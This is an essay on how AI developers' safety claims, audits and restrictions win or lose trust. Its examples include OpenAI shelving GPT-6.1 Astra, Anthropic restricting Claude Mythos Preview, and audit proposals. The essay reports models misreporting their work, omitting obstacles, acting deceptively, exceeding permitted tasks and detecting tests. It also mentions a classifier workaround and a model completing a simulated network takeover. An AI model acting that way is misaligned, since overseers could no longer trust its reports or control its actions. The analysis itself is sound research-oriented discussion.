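A safety claim can lower trust. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Amodei makes people think of danger whenever he presents Anthropic as the safe AI company. By the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, in case these reminded people of crashes. Pan Am instead advertised its security in the 1980s, while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie and killed 270 people.

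The airline comparison has limits. The Lockerbie bombing shows that later events can badly undermine a reassuring claim, but it doesn't show that the campaign had reduced trust before the bombing. Airlines can also say little about safety because governments certify their aircraft and license their pilots. If an AI developer stopped talking about safety, customers would often have no official certificate to rely on instead. Gioino also notes that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, so the same message may put off the public but attract businesses.

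### Costly signals

A claim is more informative if it would be harder for an unsafe developer to make than for a safe one. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find a degree harder to get. Scholars of international relations used similar reasoning to explain how rival states convince each other that a threat or promise is sincere.

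*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, applied the idea to AI. It describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. It distinguishes four ways of creating the cost:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
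- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for instance by building a large testing facility.
- Instalment costs continue into the future, as when a company agrees to years of checks on how it uses its AI chips.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. A company might invest in models whose workings are easier to interpret and later benefit from understanding them better.

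An expensive action isn't automatically a good signal. If a testing laboratory costs €50 million, it costs a careless developer €50 million too, and a rich one might build it for the publicity. Suppose instead that a developer promises to pay €100 million if outsiders break a particular safeguard within a year. A developer with a strong safeguard has a 2% chance of paying, so the promise costs it €2 million on average. One with a weak safeguard has a 40% chance, and an average cost of €40 million. If the promise brings in €10 million of extra business, only the developer with the strong safeguard gains by making it. (These numbers are invented too.)

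The brief was mainly about how governments reveal their intentions, but it included a case study on companies that release language models. One example was Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar. Helen Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic was sensitive. CSET also warned that commercial firms may think about costs differently from governments, and that audiences without context can misread signals. A chatbot user might mistake a costly delay for a technical problem.

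### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

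Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in this improvement. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also keep trying when it should stop and ask.

Shelving the model left OpenAI without its new flagship just before its annual conference for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits the company for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it. If an unsafe developer would have released the model anyway, OpenAI's decision to shelve it is good evidence that the company takes safety seriously.

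A less scrupulous company might also have shelved the model, perhaps to suggest that its technology was too powerful to release. Jackson doubts this explanation because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. Poor product quality is harder to dismiss as a reason. Few businesses want to pay for a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so even a company that cared only about sales could sensibly have shelved it.

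OpenAI was also under pressure. On the same day, it apologised for hacking Australian government websites in June, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. A company in that position might hold back a risky model to protect itself in court.

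Any pressure that would make an unsafe developer behave well makes good behaviour weaker evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe developer would shelve such a model with a probability of 0.6 and an unsafe one with a probability of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a customer who started at even odds should be 86% confident that a developer is safe after it shelves the model. If lawsuits and bad press raise the unsafe developer's probability to 0.3, she should be only 67% confident.

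It also turned out that OpenAI lost little by scrapping the planned October release. It kept the underlying model to build on and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the time, OpenAI had commercial reasons both to look responsible and to have a new flagship model.

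GPT-6.2 offers a partial check on how strict OpenAI's standard was. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The faults may have been much worse in GPT-6.1, but customers can't test an unreleased model. Jain had told reporters that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't specify how high the bar was. If OpenAI had published a numerical limit in September, it would have tied its hands, in CSET's terms, and customers could have compared GPT-6.2 with that limit in November.

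OpenAI did publish other bad news about GPT-6.2, including weaker resistance to jailbreaks in early tests. After those tests, it changed which requests the model refuses. thezvi praises the company for reporting this plainly but worries that the model's scores may be misleading, because it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the model's cybersecurity limits and admitted that this would obstruct some legitimate research. Such an admission is more believable than praise because it gives customers a reason to choose another product.

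### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back because it behaved badly in tests, while Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its capabilities. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected companies and maintainers of important software access so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

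Critics called this marketing. The warning made the model sound powerful, and the short list of famous partners made access look exclusive. A company short of computing power would also have had reason to limit the number of customers, whatever it thought about the danger.

The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It was also the first to complete a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

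The security firm AISLE gave smaller, cheaper models isolated pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and several of the models found the flaws too. This casts some doubt on how far ahead Mythos Preview was. But these models didn't have to search through millions of lines to find the right piece of code, which is much of the work.

These tests make it hard to maintain that Anthropic invented the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of its motives, because a company that wanted publicity and one that wanted to protect the public would both have announced a powerful hacking model if they had one. The length of the restriction could be better evidence. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards. A critic could conclude that the danger had never been so great, and a supporter that Anthropic had used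 the time to build the safeguards, which the institute tested separately.

### What an audit could establish

The AI Security Institute tested what models can do, but to verify claims about a developer's conduct, outsiders need access to its internal information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of the most advanced developers, then publish their conclusions. They argue that publishing more documents can't replace this, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret and most readers couldn't interpret them.

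Auditors would examine the whole company, because testing only the public service could miss risks elsewhere. For example, a developer's public service might have excellent filters, but an attacker could steal the model from a poorly protected research server and run it without filters.

The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What readers must still take on trust | Rough cost |
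|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | That the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | That unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors | $1 million or more |
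| 3, high | Years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits by several teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

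Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all advanced developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 auditors could already work at level 1 and had done so in a few pilots. Level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if developers, governments and charities invested soon.

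Lower-level audits can catch carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them about itself. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, but they could still miss a secret training run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of sound companies pass a level 1 audit, along with 20% of careless ones and 90% of deceptive ones. If a customer thought a company equally likely to be sound or careless, a pass would raise their confidence that it was sound from 50% to 83%. If they thought it equally likely to be sound or deceptive, a pass would raise that confidence only to 51%. The pharmacy chain's compliance officer doubts his supplier's honesty, so the first certificate the supplier is likely to obtain would be of little use to him.

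Certificates also go out of date. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards two months after launch, so an audit from June would not have covered the August version. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

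Some of the co-authors work for organisations that already test AI models, and others work for an insurer or a certification company. These organisations could earn money if audits became standard, so readers have some reason to discount the argument for more audits. The table's column on what readers must still take on trust deserves less suspicion, because it draws attention to the limits of audits.

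### Who pays and who chooses

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for months or years, with access to its models, documents and staff. They could watch a release decision as it happens, whereas a visiting auditor sees only the records afterwards. Level 3 of the audit proposal depends on this continuous access.

Working closely with a developer's staff for years could also make an evaluator less independent. She may eat lunch with the people she assesses and hope to work for the company. Auditing firms in other industries limit this risk with public registers of financial ties and waiting periods before an auditor can join a company she has assessed. Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for AI, and they want someone other than the developer to pay for audits at level 3. An evaluator who isn't paid by the developer may still go easy on it if it can withdraw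 her access.

Letting a developer choose its tester can be as damaging as letting it pay the tester. In the earlier example, an unsafe developer's model had a 20% chance of passing an outside test. If the developer secretly hires three independent testers and publishes only the best result, its chance of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A safe developer would get at least one pass almost every time. After a published pass, a customer who knows about this practice would raise their confidence that the developer is safe from 50% to only 67%, instead of 83%. A customer who doesn't know about it would still go to 83%, which is too high.

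The way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, whose owners had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

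The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether payment, random assignment or the checks mattered most. A chimney is also easier to check than a language model, because a second inspector can measure the same smoke. But governments could copy the design by charging every large AI developer a fee and assigning evaluators to each one.

Existing laws leave developers considerable freedom:

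- In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for the AI Act's rules on the most capable models commit to using outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but does not make them commission an audit.
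- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary measures that include third-party safety assessments, in place of new rules, Claims Journal reports. A voluntary assessment can be rigorous, but an unsafe developer is less likely to volunteer for a rigorous one. Customers therefore need to know who did the assessment, what the assessors could see, and whether the company could have kept a bad result private.

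### Do labels and disclosures improve judgement?

Even a rigorous audit helps the public only if people react to it sensibly. Researchers have tested how people respond to labels and disclosures, but mostly those about products and advisers rather than AI developers.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label that certifies digital services. Respondents trusted AI systems more and were more willing to use them when the systems carried the label. The effect was larger when the stakes were high. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and the study did not test whether people could tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones.

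An explanation can prevent a loss of trust, but too much detail can undo the benefit. In René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), 103 students on an online course received grades that an algorithm had calculated from their classmates' marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. If they received the raw marks along with the explanation, their trust was lower again. For students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference to trust. A detailed system card might likewise do little for satisfied customers' trust and further reduce trust among some dissatisfied ones.

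Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people's judgements worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, their suggestions averaged about $16.50. When they earned more for high estimates, the average was about $20 if the estimators didn't know this and about $24 if they did, perhaps because the advisers felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

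Everyone already knows that AI developers profit from their models, so disclosing this in a system card would probably do little to protect readers. Developers do have more to lose from exaggerating than anonymous students in a laboratory, because reporters and competitors may expose them.

The first two experiments measured trust but not calibration. A label that raised belief in true and false claims equally would not change the calibration score. A label would improve calibration only if it appeared more often on true claims and people noticed when it was missing.

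Researchers could test this by inventing 20 developers, half of them safe. Participants would learn how often safe and unsafe developers pass an outside test, then see either a developer's own statement or a test result and estimate the chance that the developer is safe. With the probabilities from the start of this section, they should answer about 52% after the statement and 83% after a pass. If they answered 75% in both cases, they would be giving the statement too much weight and the outside test too little.

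## When do people accept a restriction made for safety?

Whether people believe a safety claim is a separate question from whether they accept the resulting change. The retired chemistry teacher believed everything the developer said about its classifier but still rejected it, while other customers put up with a restriction without believing the reasons for it.

### Acceptance, compliance and resignation

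A person accepts a restriction if she thinks the developer had good enough reasons for it, even though she loses something by it. She complies if she does what it requires. She is resigned to it if she still objects but has stopped trying to do anything about it.

Suppose three biologists, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each ask a chatbot about a virus. It refuses to answer, and they all look up the answers in a textbook. The developer's logs show three refusals and no complaints. A month later, someone publishes a way of wording questions that gets past the classifier that blocked them. Ana doesn't use it, and tells a colleague that the block should stay. Ben uses it the same afternoon, because he had complied only while he knew no way around the block. Chloe stopped asking the chatbot about viruses weeks ago and ignores the workaround. She wouldn't fill in an appeal form if the developer added one,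 because she doesn't expect it would change anything.

Only Ana accepts the restriction, but a developer that counted complaints would have put all three in the same group. It would learn more by asking customers whether they would choose to keep the restriction for everyone, or by watching whether they evade it when that becomes easy. Cancellations could also mislead the developer, since Ana might move to a specialised tool to get the answers and still support the restriction.

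### Trust in whoever decides

Michael Siegrist, who helped develop the theory that trust rests on shared values, has also studied how trust affects people's acceptance of technologies. In 2000, he and George Cvetkovich asked people about the risks and benefits of technologies and activities, and about their trust in the authorities responsible. People with more trust saw smaller risks and larger benefits in hazards they knew little about, but trust had no significant correlation with perceived risks or benefits for hazards they knew well.

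Most chatbot users know little about biological weapons, so whether they accept a block on questions about viruses may depend largely on how much they trust the developer. A biologist can judge for herself how dangerous her question was. If the finding carries over to AI safeguards, trust will have the least effect on whether biologists accept the block, even though they are the people whose work is most disrupted.

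In *Trust and Risk Perception* (2021), Siegrist reviews the field and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. Most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about cause and effect. For example, when Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon analysed British attitudes to genetically modified food in 2005, trust in regulators looked more like a consequence of those attitudes than a cause. Similarly, a user might distrust a developer because it blocked her question.

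Accepting a restriction also differs from accepting a technology. *Beyond Risk Reduction* found that Chinese respondents with more trust of any kind expected more benefits from AI, and that expected benefits best predicted whether they accepted it. A chatbot mostly benefits the person using it, but a block on weapons questions mostly benefits other people, so trust would have to increase acceptance of the block in some other way, perhaps by making users more likely to believe that the danger to others is real.

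### Fair procedure

In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied how people react to legal procedures. People in a dispute were willing to let someone else decide it, provided that they could present their own case. Gerald Leventhal later proposed six criteria for a fair procedure, which apply outside courts too:

- It treats people consistently, and doesn't change from one day to the next.
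- The person who decides has no stake in the result.
- The decision rests on accurate information.
- There is a way to correct mistakes.
- The procedure meets ethical standards.
- It takes account of the views of the groups it affects.

An AI developer that sets its own restrictions has trouble meeting the criterion about stakes, because blocking requests may save it money or protect it from lawsuits. The classifier that kept blocking the chemistry teacher did not meet the criterion about correction, because she had no way to appeal.

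The psychologist Tom Tyler studied obedience to the law by interviewing 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of them again a year later. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people were more likely to obey if they considered the authorities legitimate. Their view of the authorities depended more on how fairly the police and courts had treated them than on whether they got what they wanted. Tyler relied on people's own reports of how often they broke the law, and they may have understated it.

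*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) combined 183 studies of fairness, mostly related to work. The table gives some of the resulting correlations.

| Reaction | Fair outcome | Fair procedure | Adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Trust | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Good opinion of the management or system | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
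| Withdrawal, such as absence or quitting | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.21 |
| Negative reactions, such as theft or retaliation | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.29 |

People who think a procedure is fair tend to trust those in charge, and trust is linked about as strongly to a fair outcome. Satisfaction and staying are linked more closely to a fair outcome than to a fair procedure. A good appeals process might therefore help a developer keep a blocked customer's trust, even if she still dislikes the block and leaves.

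The columns overlap because some of the studies counted explanations and polite treatment as part of the procedure. The figures are correlations, and people who like a decision may judge the procedure more kindly. Employees also have more to lose by leaving than most chatbot users do.

Inviting feedback may do little by itself. When Colquitt and colleagues held the fairness of outcomes and the other influences constant, having a chance to present one's case had a separate effect of only 0.03 on how fair people thought a procedure was, compared with 0.30 for Leventhal's criteria. Those criteria include considering people's views, so the two measures overlap, and the small effect doesn't mean that being heard is worthless. But it suggests that the teacher would gain little from a feedback form if nobody corrected the mistakes she reported.

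Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue that researchers can't study the effects of outcomes and procedures separately. In their account, a fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad outcome. Someone whose questions are never blocked has little reason to ask how a developer handles appeals.

### Explanations

John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt combined 54 independent samples in *To justify or excuse?* (2003), a meta-analysis of the effects of explaining a decision. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought the decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the outcome was unfavourable, and excuses helped more than justifications.

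Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, distinguish excuses from justifications. Somebody who makes an excuse admits that the event is bad but denies responsibility for it. Somebody who offers a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the event is less bad than it looks, or that it serves a higher purpose. "A court ordered us to block these questions" is an excuse, and "We block these questions to prevent attacks" is a justification. Developers usually choose their own safety restrictions, so an honest developer can often offer only a justification, which is the less effective kind of explanation.

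Customers may differ from employees here. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a 1996 study by Donald Conlon and Noel Murray of how companies answered complaints. Customers reacted better when the company accepted responsibility than when it denied it, and an apology combined with a justification worked better than either alone. People who complain have probably already decided whom to blame, so an excuse is unlikely to change their minds. A developer could apply this by telling the teacher that it chose a strict setting to prevent poisonings, admitting that the setting blocks too many harmless questions, and apologizing.

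A poor explanation can be worse than none. In one experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk review, observers thought a diversity policy was less fair after reading an inadequate excuse for it than after reading no explanation. In another, people who received bad news with a polite message or an apology, but no real reasons, felt more unfairly treated than people who received no message. A pop-up that says only "We made this change to keep everyone safe" could have the same effect. Detailed reasons usually work better, but a developer that explains exactly why its classifier flagged a question also shows attackers how to reword their questions to avoid being flagged.

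Explanations might help to build trust, but how well they work also depends on how much trust people already have. When a hospital reorganised its nurses' work, nurses were more likely to believe the management's reasons if they already had a good relationship with the hospital and if their colleagues believed the reasons too. A developer's explanation may therefore convince people who already admire the developer without changing its critics' minds.

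### Loss of freedom

People sometimes resist a restriction just because it limits their freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance in 1966. According to his theory, when a freedom people believe they have is threatened, they feel an urge to restore it, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive. The urge is stronger if the freedom is important to them.

Laboratory experiments have found that people want an option more after losing it, and a ban on phosphate detergents, which pollute water, may have had a similar effect. Miami banned the detergents in the early 1970s, while Tampa, another city in Florida, still allowed them. Michael Mazis and colleagues found that women in Miami rated phosphate detergents as more effective than women in Tampa did. The comparison involved only two cities, which may have differed in other ways.

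Brehm's theory implies that a block present from a model's launch should provoke less reactance than the same block added a year later, because users who never had a particular freedom have less to restore. It also implies that people may object to losing a choice even if they would rarely have used it. Complaints about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o included the loss of choice.

People seem to accept a restriction they can't avoid but resist one they might still prevent. In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told participants that experts believed lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Participants who read that the government would definitely introduce the limits viewed them more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who read that the government would probably introduce them, but might not, viewed them less favourably than the comparison group.

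By this reasoning, a developer that says it "may" restrict a model next month could provoke more anger than one that announces a firm date. But people may accept a definite restriction partly because they talk themselves into liking what they can't change. The biologist Chloe might say in a survey that she supports the block, even though she would have opposed it if she thought she could stop it. A developer that wants to know whether its reasons persuaded people should therefore ask them before the decision is final.

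### The effort of complying

Safety restrictions also take time and effort to follow. Computer security researchers have studied this for years, because employees often evade measures meant to protect their employers. Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. In 2008 they proposed that each employee has a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will put into security for the company's benefit. Every password change and blocked website uses up some of it. When it runs out, employees start looking for ways around the rules.

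The idea helps explain why a small new restriction can cause a large reaction. Suppose a pharmacy assistant has already logged in twice, confirmed her identity and reworded two questions that a chatbot refused, and it then refuses a third. This refusal takes no longer than the others but does more damage, because it leads her to use a chatbot on her own phone that has no agreement with the pharmacy about customers' data. Seventeen interviews can't establish how large such a budget is or whether it refills overnight, so the idea is better for understanding behaviour than for predicting it.

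In 2009, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that users who ignore security advice are often rational, because the effort of following it outweighs the losses it prevents. The advice takes everyone's time every day but helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. He estimated that if users spent even one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, their time would be worth about 100 times as much as all the money lost to this kind of fraud.

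The users Herley describes could ignore the advice, but a user can't ignore a classifier that refuses to answer. She can still reword the question, switch to another company's model or run an unrestricted one herself. Advice about fraud mainly protects the person who follows it, so she can weigh its drawbacks against its benefits. A safeguard against weapons mainly protects strangers, so it might be worth a great deal to society but almost nothing to the user. Herley's argument explains why she would reject the safeguard, but doesn't show that the developer should remove it.

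### Why a sound safeguard can look foolish

Even a very accurate safety classifier will mostly flag harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table also shows what happens if the developer reduces the share of harmless requests flagged to 0.15%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

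| | 1% of harmless requests flagged | 0.15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | about 1,500 |
| All flagged requests | 10,098 | about 1,599 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmless | 99% | 94% |

The improved classifier makes 85% fewer false alarms, the same reduction that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's biology-related interventions. But 94% of the requests it flags are harmless. It could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests if half of its flags were to be correct. The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the original classifier would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly flag another 9,900 requests, so half of its flags would be correct.

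A user who means no harm will see every flag as a mistake, no matter how good the classifier is. If she asks ten questions a day and flags are spread evenly, the original classifier will wrongly block about 36 of her questions a year, and the improved one will block five or six. In practice, flags cluster on particular subjects, so a chemistry teacher may be flagged every day and a novelist never.

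She can learn something from experience about the rate of false alarms, but nothing about how many attackers the classifier stops. A useless classifier that flagged 1% of all requests at random would catch about one of the 100 harmful requests instead of 99, and she would still see 36 pointless refusals a year. To know which classifier she has, she needs evidence from someone who has tested it with harmful requests.

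Public discussion is likely to be just as one-sided, because harmless users post screenshots of absurd refusals, while attackers seldom announce that a safeguard stopped them. Nobody sees the disasters that a safeguard prevents. Herley noticed a similar problem with web browsers' warnings about faulty security certificates. As far as he could tell, all the warnings users saw were false alarms, so users had good reason to learn to click past them.

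A safeguard may be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose each false alarm wastes five minutes and people's time is worth €30 an hour. The original classifier's 9,999 false alarms then cost about €25,000. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests would have led to an attack that did €1 billion of damage, catching 99 of those requests prevents €99 million of damage on average. But if only 1 in 10 million would have led to such an attack, the expected benefit is about €9,900, and the classifier costs more than it saves. Nobody knows the figure for biological weapons, so people who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether the restriction is justified.

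False alarms might also do far more harm than a five-minute delay. A doctor who gets no answer in an emergency, or a security researcher who can't fix a flaw before criminals find it, may suffer a loss that doesn't show up in an average. A developer that counts only interruptions will underestimate this harm.

### When the benefit goes to strangers

Most of the people who lose time to false alarms are not the people the safeguard protects. Trust might help overcome this conflict of interest. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results from experiments in which people chose between their own interest and a common one. In a typical game, two players each earn $3 if both cooperate and $2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets $1 and the other gets $4.

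Balliet and Van Lange measured the conflict in such games by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation by the gap between the best and worst results. A lower number means more conflict, and this game's value is (3 − 2) / (4 − 1), or 0.33. The correlation between players' expectation that others would cooperate and their own cooperation was 0.65 in games with a value of 0.33 and 0.45 in games with a value of 0.50. Trust seems to matter more when people have more to gain by acting selfishly.

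Trust correlated less strongly with behaviour between groups (0.43) than between individuals (0.60), and a conflict over a safeguard is more like one between groups, namely users and the general public. The players also trusted or distrusted one another, and no authority like a developer imposed a rule on them. Some may have assumed that others would act as they themselves did, which would produce a correlation even if trust had no effect.

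Part of the conflict over safeguards resembles these games. Every biologist would like to be exempt from the block while it continues to stop attackers. If she suspects that the developer quietly exempts its largest customers, she will feel exploited, like the player who gets $1. She might be more willing to accept the block if she is confident that it applies equally to everyone, or that any exemptions follow published rules.

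But a biologist, unlike the players in the games, may be worse off if everyone cooperates than if no one does. Suppose a block costs her €200 of working time a year and lowers her own risk of dying in an attack by an amount she values at €5. She loses €195 a year even if everybody else accepts the block too. If she trusts the developer, she may believe that the block protects millions of strangers and accept it for their sake. If she believes this and still thinks €195 is too much to pay for other people's safety, more trust won't help. The developer would have to reduce her loss, for instance by giving her access after an identity check, or compensate her with a lower price.

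Giving people a say in the decision could help too. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued for more public participation in assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, partly because it would make the public more likely to accept the decisions. For an AI safeguard, it is hard to decide whom to include. Users can complain, cancel or join a customer panel, but someone the safeguard saves from poisoning may have no account and will never know they were in danger. A panel of only biologists might vote to loosen a block on biology questions, while a panel of people who never ask about biology might vote to tighten it, because in each case other people would bear the consequences.

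## What do engineers and business customers need before they accept a change?

People who work with AI models for a living often have less choice about a safety restriction than a user, who can close her account if she dislikes it. An engineer at the developer may have to build the restriction, an engineer elsewhere may have to rewrite her software because of it, and an operator may have to explain it to customers who have never heard of the developer. Even if they agree with the reasons, they need time to adapt, and some can't do their work without an exemption.

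### What managers reward

A developer's engineers can compare its safety claims with what their managers reward. If a manager praises careful testing and then promotes whoever launches fastest, her team will learn to launch fast. Psychologists use the term safety climate for employees' shared impression of how much safety counts when it competes with goals such as speed. Dov Zohar introduced a measure of safety climate in 1980 and surveyed workers in 20 Israeli factories. The workers' impression of managers' attitudes to safety was one of the two most important parts of the climate. Safety inspectors gave higher ratings to the safety programmes of factories with a better climate.

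In 2006 Sharon Clarke combined 32 studies of safety climate. Employees who reported a better climate followed safety rules more, but climate was more strongly linked to voluntary safety work, such as raising concerns, and only weakly linked to accidents. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies and found that employees' knowledge and motivation predicted safe behaviour best, followed closely by safety climate. Of all the factors they compared, the climate shared by a work group was most strongly associated with accidents and injuries.

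Much of this research comes from workplaces where people who take shortcuts may injure themselves. An engineer who skips a test on a language model won't be injured, and she may never learn whether skipping it hurt anyone else. So what her managers reward could matter more than it does in a factory, but neither meta-analysis covered AI developers.

Outsiders learn about the climate inside AI companies mostly from employees who speak publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI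 dropped these agreements after journalists exposed them. Until then, the public had heard mainly from former employees who were willing to risk a great deal of money.

In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), signatories had to prove their employment with a company email address or other evidence. One is listed under the pseudonym Roon as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Readers can be fairly confident that the signatories work where they say they do, but can't tell how many colleagues disagreed with the letter, or agreed but didn't sign because they feared for their jobs. If 60 of a company's 3,000 engineers sign a letter, the share who agree with it could be 5% or 90%.

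Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work is better evidence of its managers' priorities than of its engineers' opinions. It took people away from products that earn money, so their colleagues could reasonably conclude that security mattered to managers. But a company might also need such a transfer because it had neglected security, and an engineer who had to abandon a year's work on a product may have resented the move.

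An anonymous survey of a developer's whole technical staff would be more informative than letters, resignations or transfers. An outside body could ask every year whether delaying a launch over a bad test result would harm an engineer's career, and publish the answers with the response rate.

### Building on a model that can change

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned programmers, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Baltes and colleagues apply his warning to AI-written code, but it also fits software that sends requests to a language model over the internet. The engineer who writes that software can't inspect the model, and the model's developer may be able to change it overnight.

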